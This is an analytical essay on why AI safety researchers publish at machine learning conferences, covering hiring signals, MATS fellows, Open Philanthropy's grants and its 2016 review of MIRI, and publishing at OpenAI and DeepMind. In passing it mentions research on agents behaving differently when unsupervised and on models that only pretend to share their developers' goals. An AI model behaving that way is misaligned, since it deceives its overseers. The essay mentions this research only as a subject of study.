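The case for papers as a hiring requirement rests on what economists call signalling. An employer cannot see how good a newcomer is at research, so it looks for something that a strong candidate can get more cheaply than a weak one. Suppose a job is worth 12 months of effort to any applicant. A strong researcher needs 6 months to get a paper accepted, and a weak one, after several rejections, needs 20. Only the strong researcher will bother, so the employer can hire whoever has the paper, even if its subject is of no use to them. The signal works as long as

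cost to a strong candidate < value of the job < cost to a weak candidate

If AI tools cut the time a weak researcher needs to write a paper to 8 months, weak and strong researchers will both write papers, and the employer can no longer use papers to tell the researchers apart. Peer review helps by keeping bad papers hard to publish.

Safety employers can also use recommendations. One from a trusted colleague is more informative than a conference acceptance and takes the employer almost no effort to get, but the candidate must have worked with someone the employer trusts. MATS exists partly to arrange such work. Asked in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 alumni mentioned skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor.

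Getting into a selective programme is also a signal, and several commenters on Thomas-Walters's article argued that this screening saves employers a good deal of work. The signal may be losing value as programmes multiply. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes the field's training as strongly oriented towards producing researchers, and Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. With that many fellows, employers need another way to tell them apart.

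Work trials let employers observe a candidate's work directly. Some of those interviewed in 2025 wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a full fellowship does. Others thought even three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Trials also take up senior researchers' time, which is these organisations' scarcest resource.

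MATS has found coding tests a poor guide to how well people do research. Over three cohorts, applicants' scores on the CodeSignal programming test predicted admission fairly well. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70 to 78% of the time. Among those admitted, however, scores had essentially no correlation with mentors' later ratings. The test may still have screened out people who would have struggled, but the ratings can't show this because they don't cover rejected applicants.

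A forum post can show safety organisations how someone thinks, because their staff can usually judge the argument. People outside the field often can't. A commenter on a post by David Krueger reported showing LessWrong articles to people in machine learning, who had never heard of the authors or could not assess an argument with so little code or mathematics.

Conference papers matter most for candidates who are not yet known in the field, and for those applying to universities or companies where the person reading the CV is not an alignment specialist. For a MATS fellow applying to a small safety nonprofit, the mentor's opinion probably matters more than a conference paper.

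Fellows worry about papers more than these interviews suggest they need to. At the end of the summer 2023 programme, 75% told MATS that their publication record was an obstacle to a successful alignment career, and more than 60% said the same at the end of the next programme. They may have been wrong about what employers wanted. It is also possible that hiring managers described how they choose among finalists, while many fellows feared being turned down long before that stage.

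That fear is reasonable for people applying to MATS itself, because reviewers of recent cohorts scored applicants on their publication records. An unnamed analyst who studied the 2026 selection recommended keeping that score and giving less weight to the coding test. Published work therefore helps people get into MATS, though many of them join to build a publication record.

### What newcomers hear about publishing

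In *Publish or perish* (2023), Krueger urged alignment researchers outside academia to write up their work properly and submit it to machine learning conferences. Researchers had told Krueger they didn't do this because everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they had no time. Krueger replied that they were missing people with useful expertise they had never met, and suggested that funders make funding conditional on legible output. Krueger added, more cynically, that staying unpublished protects researchers from competition because anyone interested in the subject has to come and talk to them. Several readers objected that anyone can read forum posts for free.

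The most substantial objection was that writing for conferences takes time. One commenter thought it would halve the amount of research some people did, and would do more harm still if it changed what they chose to work on. The commenter added that thousands of academics were already writing papers for their funders, so a dozen more would make little difference. Another commenter replied that most of the benefit of publication goes to other people, so researchers who consider only their own interests will publish too little. This commenter also noted that the objector had a PhD, and that a beginner without one would struggle to be taken seriously with no formal publications. For MATS fellows, this last point is probably the strongest argument for publishing, because established researchers can ignore conferences only by relying on other credentials.

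Putting a forum post on arXiv is a compromise that makes the work visible in Google Scholar and easier for academics to cite, without peer review. It can take less than an hour if the post already resembles a paper. However, arXiv's moderators twice rejected an early interpretability post by Neel Nanda, the second time after it had been reformatted as an academic paper. Another post took perhaps 20 hours to write and more than 100 further hours to turn into a preprint, though its authors thought much of the extra work improved it.

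Nanda, who has supervised more than 20 papers and takes on fellows through MATS, gives more practical advice in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025). Nanda has a low opinion of peer review, citing an experiment in which NeurIPS gave some 2021 submissions to two separate sets of reviewers and compared their decisions. Nanda thinks that in safety, doing work people respect matters more than getting into conferences, but accepts that first-author papers at top conferences can really help a career, especially the first one or two. Nanda therefore advises mentees to spend most of a project doing the best science they can, then tailor the paper to reviewers near the end. They can undo any changes that make the paper worse before posting it on arXiv.

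A researcher who follows this advice does the same research whether or not they plan to submit it to a conference, and submits it for the credential. This works only if reviewers might accept that kind of research. Nanda concedes that reviewers undervalue careful replications and negative results, and that the standard paper has no place for the hunches and practical lessons that are often a project's most valuable product. Nanda puts those in an appendix or a blog post.

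### Questions that fit into ten weeks

If NeurIPS keeps its early May deadline, winter 2027 fellows will finish about three and a half weeks before it. Nanda recommends switching from research to writing a month before a deadline, so the timing suits a conference paper fairly well. Nanda also advises beginners to pick projects with an obvious story, such as a new method that beats the best existing one on some measure. They can finish a project like that in a few months, and reviewers know how to assess it.

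The fellows' subjects are consistent with this pressure. In summer 2023, a third of final projects involved evaluations or demonstrations of what models can do, and a fifth involved interpretability. The following winter, interpretability featured in 52% of presentations. In both areas, a fellow can often get a first result within days. But the mentors may have preferred these subjects anyway, and by 2023 there were capable models to run such experiments on.

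The job market pushed in the same direction. Iterators can contribute almost at once, but Connectors need a long time to absorb other people's ideas before they produce anything useful. Training many Connectors would be very costly and yield little along the way, in the judgment of yams and colleagues. In the comments on *Talent needs in technical AI safety*, the forum version of the report, one critic warned newcomers about the streetlight effect, named after the man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there. The critic argued that experiments on current models attract money and give quick feedback but avoid the hardest problems, which concern minds unlike today's systems. Another commenter replied that useful discoveries often start when someone tries something simple and gets a surprising result, and that researchers can sometimes build a new streetlight.

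Conference deadlines are probably not the main reason for the narrowing, because the length of the programme would limit what fellows could attempt anyway. The most common publication among early fellows was a LessWrong post, which has no deadline, but a fellow who wants to post a finished result by the last week still has to choose a small question. Conferences add a preference for small questions with a clear baseline and a measurable improvement.

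MATS has started a longer programme, a Residency of 6 to 24 months. It says that problems such as overseeing AI systems too complex for humans to check often take years of sustained work. Employers may come to want the people it trains. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments that Iterators do now.

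## Open Philanthropy's grants for alignment research

Open Philanthropy has given far more to alignment research than any other foundation, so if researchers turned to conferences because funders needed work they could judge, the effect should be easiest to see there. It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025, and most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, whose foundation is called Good Ventures. Its public grants for AI safety came to about $400 million in 2025. Its technical safety team alone made more than $150 million in grants that year, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

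### The main grants and calls

| Date | Grant or call | Amount | What Open Philanthropy looked for | Were publications a condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Launch of CHAI | $5.6 million over five years | An academic centre that would help establish AI safety as a field | Not among the stated aims |
| August 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 for one year | Useful work despite doubts about the research | No, but a later renewal would need a case that was easier to evaluate |
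| 2017 | MIRI, renewal | $3.75 million over three years | Better evidence that the research might prove valuable | No |
| 2018–2022 | AI Fellowship | About $8.7 million for 40 PhD students | Academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, interest in AI's long-term effects | Not among the criteria |
| 2021 | Call for alignment projects on deep learning | Up to $1 million per project | A project in one of four directions, with an account of how it would reduce risk | No, only progress reports |
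| 2025 | Call for technical safety research | About $40 million in total | A project in one of 21 areas, with lessons for language models | No |

The grant for CHAI was the most openly academic. Open Philanthropy expected a university centre to make it easier for researchers to learn about and work on AI safety. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* records that Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2021 at $12.0 million over five years, partly to train more students. CHAI's students were already writing conference papers, so Open Philanthropy didn't need to request them.

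MIRI is a more informative case because it was outside academia and published much of its work in its own reports. This made it the grantee most likely to feel pressure to produce something academics could judge.

### The 2016 review of MIRI's papers

Open Philanthropy admitted it had trouble assessing MIRI. MIRI's papers often fell outside any established subfield, and few people were clearly qualified to judge them. Open Philanthropy therefore asked MIRI for its best recent results and sent them to experts, much as a journal editor would.

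MIRI chose five results from the previous 18 months, all in agent foundations. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to statements that one could settle by calculation but hasn't. One reviewer gave the example of the 10^100th digit of π. Under the usual rules of probability, the chance that this digit is 7 is either 0 or 1, because calculation fixes it, but a reasoner who can't do the calculation would more sensibly say 1/10. The other paper, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that proves things about programs that check proofs.

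Twelve people took part in the review. Eight were outsiders: seven computer science professors and a graduate student. The other four were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei, who had all co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that year. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Only Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction, one of the five results, because it was still confidential and not yet written up.

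*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) reprints an email in which the lead investigator, Nick Beckstead, said the two groups had different questions to answer. The outsiders judged whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and what they added to the understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. Open Philanthropy left the question of whether the work made AI safer to its advisers instead, who also judged how far the results advanced MIRI's own programme.

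Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers how hard it would be for someone else to get results similar to each paper's, and suggested answers such as a month's work for a student in the reviewer's department. Its *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) shows how much the answers varied. The professor who read the theorem-proving paper thought that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately. For a paper on making predictions when the outcomes arrive after ever longer delays, one reviewer thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. Another thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two.

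The reviewers also disagreed with MIRI about what the research was for. One paper described a program that takes a statement and a number *n* and estimates the statement's probability. The estimates converge as *n* grows. A professor objected that the program's running time was doubly exponential in *n*. A program that needs 2^(2^*n*) steps takes over four billion steps at *n* = 5 and the square of that at *n* = 6. Soares, then MIRI's executive director, replied that earlier ideal methods couldn't be computed at all, so even a hopelessly slow one was progress. Both were right by their own standards, but a conference reviewer would probably have agreed with the professor.

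The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive overall, with the theorem-proving paper a clear exception. In Open Philanthropy's summary, its advisers thought the total output was about what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

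Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, citing uncertainty about its own verdict, MIRI's early work in explaining the alignment problem, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. MIRI (2016) announced that the $500,000 grant was still its largest up to then.

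In the write-up, Open Philanthropy came closest to demanding work that was easy to evaluate when it discussed renewal. A renewal after one year was likely, but a year later Open Philanthropy would probably want a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for agent foundations, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. It also worried that MIRI had little contact with mainstream academia and hardly any practical experience with machine learning. A researcher who read this could reasonably conclude that conference papers would help, although Open Philanthropy never mentioned them.

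### What MIRI made of the verdict

Soares had predicted much of this. Before the reviews, he gave the paper on delayed predictions an 8% chance of a "good" rating from outsiders and the paper on estimating probabilities a 20% chance. He expected most reviewers to find the mathematics correct but to wonder whether it was hard and what it was for. He thought neither paper was very interesting alone, and that they mattered because the simplest methods for solving the two problems were incompatible and MIRI's attempts to combine them had led to logical induction. Reviewers who assessed one paper at a time were unlikely to see this.

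Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, objected to measuring progress by how difficult the results were. In comments written before the review, he argued that methods simple enough to work in a real AI will look obvious afterwards, and that hard proofs are often a sign that researchers are still confused. His argument has some merit, but it makes a research programme very hard for outsiders to assess, because neither easy nor difficult results count as evidence of success.

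The choice of papers may have counted against MIRI. Soares thought "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", which appeared at a peer-reviewed AI conference in 2016, was the most likely to impress outsiders, and gave it at least a 40% chance of a good rating. It wasn't among the five reviewed. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favoured newer staff, and wanted to avoid work that might involve Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI. Of the five, only the theorem-proving paper had appeared at a conference, and it got the best reviews. This is what one would expect if conferences and funders' reviewers valued similar things, though one paper is weak evidence.

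The exercise was also useful to MIRI, because one professor found gaps in the main proof of the paper on delayed predictions. Jessica Taylor, who co-wrote it, posted clarifications. Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect.

Soares still did not conclude that MIRI should write more for academics. He thought MIRI could add most by working on questions that did not suit existing methods and subfields, which he said were often "an awkward fit for academia". One adviser's example of good research was double Q-learning, which corrects a common learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well things will go. Soares agreed that such work was worthwhile but thought the machine learning community would do it without MIRI's help.

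### Why the next grant was larger

The 2017 grant gave MIRI an average of $1.25 million a year, two and a half times as much as before. Open Philanthropy said the main reason for the increase was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by a machine learning researcher, whom it did not name. The reviewer was the first person it had found who cared about AI safety, had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and was so enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement. Most of its advisers' arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research.

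This is good evidence that Open Philanthropy wanted academics' judgement and could get it without a conference. A foundation with enough money and contacts can commission its own peer review and choose reviewers who understand the subject. Smaller donors and the public can't easily do this. In *How effective and efficient is the funding policy of Open Philanthropy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Dunja was surprised by how few publications MIRI had listed for 2017 and asked what criteria the grant was based on. Open Philanthropy replied that it had relied largely on the expert's reasoning, but did not have permission to share the reasoning or the expert's name. Dunja would have learned less about the work from an acceptance at NeurIPS than the foundation learned from the expert, but anyone could have checked the acceptance.

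### Requirements, people and experiments

A funder can increase the number of conference papers by requiring grantees to publish them, by choosing people who already write them, or by paying for experiments that conferences tend to accept. The evidence that Open Philanthropy required publication is weak. In its 2021 call, it asked grantees for a three-page report every six months and a final report, but didn't say where or whether they should publish. Its 2025 call had no publication requirement either, and the accompanying guide to research areas linked to hundreds of papers and blog posts. A grantee who published only forum posts could apparently have met the written conditions of either call. In 2023, Krueger urged funders to make grants conditional on legible output, so presumably they did not generally do this already.

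Unwritten expectations to publish are harder to rule out. The 2021 call invited people who did outstanding work to apply for larger grants, and accepted papers would have helped applicants show that their work was outstanding. Funders also have to justify themselves to others. In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), the institute's president pointed out that the 37 teams it had supported had already published scores of scientific papers.

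Open Philanthropy's choice of people probably mattered more than any condition it set. Its AI Fellowship funded PhD students in machine learning, and in the first year Open Philanthropy chose seven from more than 180 applicants. Two of the seven biographies in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* mention best paper awards from NeurIPS. One of these two students, Noam Brown, had built a program that beat top professionals at poker. Another fellow worked on robots that learn safely in uncertain surroundings. Few of the fellows would have struck a LessWrong reader as alignment researchers. Open Philanthropy was paying good machine learning researchers to think about AI's long-term effects, and left them free to decide what research would be most valuable.

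Competition for the fellowship increased, and by 2021 Open Philanthropy was choosing four fellows from 397 applicants. That autumn, *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (Bergal, 2021) advertised the next round on the Women in Machine Learning mailing list, offering a stipend of $40,000 a year plus tuition for up to five years. Students with other funding could also apply if the fellowship's mission and community appealed to them.

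The grants from the 2021 call went largely to professors. Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* puts the total at $16.6 million, though Open Philanthropy's version of the list gives $15.7 million. Recipients of interpretability grants included David Bau at Northeastern, Roger Grosse at Toronto and Ruth Fong at Princeton, who had been one of the first seven fellows. Samuel Bowman at New York University was funded to work on human feedback. All of them ran or were starting academic groups whose students needed papers. In 2025 Open Philanthropy also offered start-up money to new professors and to people still looking for a faculty job.

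This kind of selection can greatly increase the number of safety papers at conferences even if no forum writers start submitting them.

The two calls also favoured experiments. The 2021 call covered four directions: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability, and making models truthful and honest. Open Philanthropy wanted applicants to outline their planned experiments, and offered to pay for access to OpenAI's larger language models. For work on honesty, it suggested two kinds of project that machine learning reviewers would find familiar: creating benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and developing techniques that did not harm performance on existing benchmarks.

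Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) stated its preferences more openly, marking eight of the 21 research areas as favourites. These included finding inputs that make models misbehave, testing safeguards against uncooperative models, and studying models that only pretend to share their developers' goals. It set a high bar for three other areas, including conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence, both of which would have suited the Alignment Forum. Open Philanthropy said that its choices leaned towards subjects its evaluators knew and were not a ranking by importance.

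Open Philanthropy's grants did not immediately lead to conference papers on the subjects it prioritised. Papers on AI control, which includes testing safeguards, are still rare in the three conferences' proceedings, though some 2025 grantees may not have finished their work. Funding better explains the papers on interpretability, but many researchers without safety grants also worked on that subject.

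Open Philanthropy also funded field-building, meaning the courses, student groups and career grants that bring newcomers into AI safety. This adds potential authors but doesn't by itself determine where they publish.

### Funders with other tastes

If funders' preferences affect where researchers publish, researchers funded by donors who read forum posts should submit fewer papers to conferences. The Long-Term Future Fund comes closest to being such a donor. It makes grants of roughly $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Most of the people who assess these grants have come from the same community as the applicants, and they can usually judge the quality of a LessWrong post.

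The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, with help from several recommenders who judge the applications. Tallinn's priorities include speed limits for AI development, off-switches and certification of data centres. Grantees can do useful work on these without writing papers that NeurIPS would accept. Researchers who preferred forums could apply to either fund, but together the two gave about $38 million in 2025, less than a tenth of Open Philanthropy's public total for AI safety.

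The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is the most academic of these funders. Its programme on safe learning-enabled systems, which Open Philanthropy helped fund, began in 2023 and used the NSF's usual expert review. Applicants who have recently held an NSF grant must list the publications that came from it, or state that there were none. This is about as close as any of these funders comes to requiring publication, but it mostly affects university researchers, who have many other reasons to publish.

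OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme announced in December 2023, were open to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals, including graduate students. Applicants did not need experience in alignment. Like the AI Fellowship, the programme could produce more conference papers by changing what machine learning researchers worked on.

The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025, has recruited more widely, seeking proposals from researchers in complexity theory, economics and cognitive science as well as machine learning. Economists and complexity theorists have their own journals and conferences, so a funder that wants legible alignment research may draw some of it away from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

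These differences are consistent with funders' tastes affecting where researchers publish, but they don't show how much, because researchers also choose which funders to apply to. An independent researcher who likes writing forum posts will apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, and a professor will apply to the NSF. Each would probably have published in much the same places with the other's funding.

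### Did funders lead or follow?

Open Philanthropy may simply have paid for what researchers already wanted to do, and the order of events supports this fairly well. In the first half of 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for research on making AI robust and beneficial. Open Philanthropy, which had not yet started its own large grants, contributed $1.2 million, about a sixth of what the institute awarded. Dewey helped to run that competition before joining Open Philanthropy as a programme officer.

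In May 2016, months before it received Open Philanthropy's verdict, MIRI announced that it would work on machine learning alongside agent foundations. In June, the advisers who assessed MIRI set out their own programme for machine learning researchers in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. CHAI received its grant in August, after the submission deadline for the NeurIPS conference where its students presented "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning". Open Philanthropy's interest in machine learning came largely from researchers it trusted.

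The 2021 call came after language models had become good enough to experiment on. Open Philanthropy showed a draft to readers of the Alignment Forum, but warned them that it was unlikely to add or remove research directions. By then Open Philanthropy was using its own judgement to choose those directions, although interpretability and learning from human feedback were already active subjects. The 2025 call came too late to explain the sharpest rise in safety papers, between 2023 and 2024.

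Grants that follow researchers' interests can still affect how many papers they write, because a professor who wants to study interpretability may need money for students and computing. Open Philanthropy awarded the grants from its 2021 call in April 2022, for projects of up to two years by default, so papers from them should have started to appear around the time of the rise. But the amounts were modest. If a doctoral student costs $100,000 a year and gets one paper a year into a main conference, $16.6 million would pay for about 166 papers over the life of the grants. The three conferences accepted more than four times as many safety papers in 2025 alone.

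Comparing the fellowship's winners with the applicants who narrowly missed out could provide a better test. Open Philanthropy turned down more than 170 PhD students in 2018 and nearly 400 in 2021, and some of them must have been almost as good as the winners. If the winners went on to write many more safety papers, the money probably changed what they worked on, whereas similar numbers would mean that Open Philanthropy mostly picked people who would have worked on safety anyway.

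## Safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Safety researchers at AI companies have usually finished their degrees, and their employers pay for their experiments, so they have less need than students or grantees to impress a committee or a funder. Even so, the teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have submitted papers to machine learning conferences since 2017. OpenAI started as a nonprofit in December 2015. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups, in April 2023. Both companies published freely at first and became more secretive once they were competing to sell language models. If the companies' custom of publishing research was the main reason alignment researchers went to conferences, safety papers should have become rarer as that custom weakened.

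### Why AI companies published at all

Recruiting is the best documented reason. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code. Early the next year, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, explained this openness in an email to co-chair Elon Musk. Sutskever thought OpenAI could share less of its science as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", according to VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk*. Musk answered "Yup". The email is better evidence of motive than the announcement because it wasn't written for the public.

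*Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), a dissertation based on interviews with a small number of researchers in companies and universities, reports a common understanding that firms let researchers publish to attract others and to look up to date. These two motives were hard to separate. Apple published almost nothing at the time, and researchers often concluded that its machine learning could not be very advanced. The conferences had also become places to hire. Attendance at NIPS (now NeurIPS) tripled to 3,800 between 2010 and 2015, and one interviewee said the big meetings looked almost like industry fairs.

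The researchers also wanted an academic record. All the interviewees in industry still cared about publishing, though some at start-ups accepted that they wouldn't have much time for it. One had chosen an employer partly because the job allowed them to remain in the academic community. One interviewee had returned to a university after a company laid off an entire group of machine learning "superstars", and another was going back because a change of corporate strategy had made the research more short-term. Published papers presumably made both moves easier, since universities can't read a company's internal reports.

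There is less evidence about internal promotion. In 2016, one interviewee's unnamed employer paid researchers a bonus for publishing, although it gave priority to new product features. This is weak evidence of who got promoted at OpenAI or DeepMind.

### Five works by the safety teams

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly wrote "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", presented at NIPS in 2017. They wanted to train an AI to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define. The AI tries out some behaviour, and a person watches two clips, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network then learns to predict rewards that would explain the person's choices, and the AI practises to earn as much predicted reward as it can. The person compares new clips, and the cycle repeats.

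The method assumes that people are more likely to prefer the clip with more reward, without being perfectly consistent. If R1 and R2 are the total predicted rewards of two clips,

P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

For example, if the first clip's total is 2 and the second's is 1, the network predicts that the person will choose the first clip about 73% of the time. If people choose it more often than that, training moves the two totals further apart.

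A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. The researchers also used simulated robots and Atari games that already had scores, which they hid from the AI during training and used afterwards to check the result. The AI came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on most of the robot tasks but fell short in several games. A reviewer could judge these results without an opinion about superintelligence, because the tasks were standard and the comparison was with a well-known method.

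DeepMind's safety team released its next two major works as preprints. "AI Safety Gridworlds" (2017) is a set of small two-dimensional worlds that test for eight safety problems, such as whether an agent behaves differently when its supervisor is away. In half of them, the reward the agent sees differs from a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. Two of the best learning agents of the time did poorly. "Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling" (2018) is a research agenda for extending learning from human feedback to tasks too difficult for people to judge alone, by giving them AI assistants also trained on human feedback.

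OpenAI applied the 2017 method to language models in "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", known as the InstructGPT paper, which was presented at NeurIPS in 2022. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model to predict the rankings and used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model to produce answers that the second would score highly. Reviewers like surprising results with a clear baseline, and the paper had one. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

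"Weak-to-Strong Generalization", at ICML in 2024, asks how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. OpenAI couldn't run that experiment, so it let a weak model supervise a strong one. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled the training data for the much stronger GPT-4, and the researchers measured how much of the gap between the two GPT-4 made up:

gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

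If the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and GPT-4 gets 90% after training on correct labels but 80% after training on the weak model's labels, GPT-4 has recovered two-thirds of the gap between 60% and 90%. With one of the paper's methods, GPT-4 reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The methods worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task closer to the problem the team cared about.

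The conference papers each had a method and a measurable gain, while the preprints offered a test that existing agents failed and a plan for future research. Anyone could download the preprints, and neither company had a reason to keep them out of a conference, so the difference more likely came from what reviewers would accept. NeurIPS did not open its datasets and benchmarks track until 2021, too late for the gridworlds. Testability did more than company custom to determine which of the five works became conference papers.

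### Who already had the habit

Jan Leike, who moved from DeepMind to OpenAI in 2021, is an author of all five works, so they partly reflect one person's career. He was already publishing at conferences before he joined either company. He was first author of "A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem", the 2016 paper that Soares had expected to impress Open Philanthropy's outside reviewers most. He was also first author of both preprints, so he did not send everything to reviewers despite his habit of publishing at conferences.

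Many of the researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind already wrote for machine learning conferences when they joined, and the companies let them continue. John Schulman, a founding member of OpenAI who co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, had written conference papers on reinforcement learning as a student of Pieter Abbeel at Berkeley. Collin Burns, first author of "Weak-to-Strong Generalization", had also been a doctoral student at Berkeley. Shah came to DeepMind from CHAI.

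Paul Christiano is a partial exception. As a student he had published on algorithms at theory conferences, but he set out most of his ideas about alignment on a blog until he joined OpenAI and became first author of the 2017 paper on human preferences. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who led the 2022 survey of alignment research on forums and arXiv, later joined OpenAI and co-wrote "Weak-to-Strong Generalization". Both may have picked up the custom of publishing at machine learning conferences from colleagues. Both papers also required engineers and computing power that the two men gained at OpenAI, and Kirchner's required access to GPT-4.

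A much larger set of papers gives some support to the idea that people brought the norm with them. In *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026) used language models to examine 56,800 papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and two general AI conferences. The share with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had fallen by 2024. From 2018 onwards, however, papers with industry authors documented their methods more fully than purely academic ones. Coakley and colleagues suggest that the research companies still send to conferences may be essentially academic, done by people with academic backgrounds who follow academic standards, but they did not look at the authors' careers.

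### DeepMind tightens its rules

On April 1, 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder to publish, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers now needed several approvals before publishing. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI were embargoed for six months, and the rules most affected work that could reveal valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field.

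A six-month embargo can double the time between finishing a paper and presenting it at a conference. A team that finishes a paper in early May can submit it to NeurIPS and present it in December, seven months later. If the embargo delays submission until November, the next deadline among the three conferences is ICML's in late January, and the team presents the paper in July, 14 months after finishing it. By then, the model in the experiments may well be out of use.

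One researcher had complained publicly a month before the newspaper's story. Nicholas Carlini, who finds ways to make machine learning systems fail, had joined Google Brain in 2018 straight from a PhD. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) explained a move to Anthropic, a rival company, by saying that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. Outsiders might not have noticed because Carlini kept publishing, but only by forcing papers through regardless of the rules. This is good first-hand evidence that the norm had weakened and that a determined researcher could still act on it. However, it concerns security research, so the alignment team may have had an easier time, and Carlini kept the details of the dispute private.

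Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time, later told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure meant companies couldn't share some things as openly as before. He called this a shame but understandable.

DeepMind found recruiting harder as it published less, which is what one would expect if companies publish to recruit. Zeki Data, a firm that tracks research and engineering staff, found that DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two in the third quarter of 2026. Its share of all such hires in Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's publication rules may have contributed.

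The current and former employees whom Nolan interviewed talked instead about rivals' pay offers, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. OpenAI's own figures also count against the theory. It had 5.7 arrivals for each departure in 2025, years after it stopped describing how it built its best models. Publishing probably helps attract some researchers, especially those who think of themselves as scientists, but a company with enough money and a leading product can evidently hire without it.

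Companies also began to retreat from conferences well before the 2025 rules. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the industry-funded share of papers at top AI conferences fell after 2020, and suggests that companies were turning to cheaper and faster ways of publishing. A falling share of a fast-growing total can still mean more papers, so neither this nor the count by Coakley and colleagues proves that companies published less. But the share of safety papers at the three main conferences rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, after industry's share had peaked, so the companies' custom of publishing at conferences was, if anything, weakening at the time.

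### System cards, blogs and preprints

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, during the conference where it presented the InstructGPT paper. It had trained ChatGPT with nearly the same method as InstructGPT but introduced it in a blog post. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data and hardware, citing competition and safety. It attached a system card, a document describing a model's risks, the tests that the company and outside experts ran, and the safeguards the company added. OpenAI has released similar documents with most of its major models since.

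A system card reports results about a model on the day it becomes available, sooner than any conference could publish them. However, the company decides which tests to describe, and no independent referee can demand a better baseline or reject the document. A few pages in a system card with many contributors also count for less with a future university employer than a first-author paper, so safety researchers who want an academic record have a reason to write up the same work separately.

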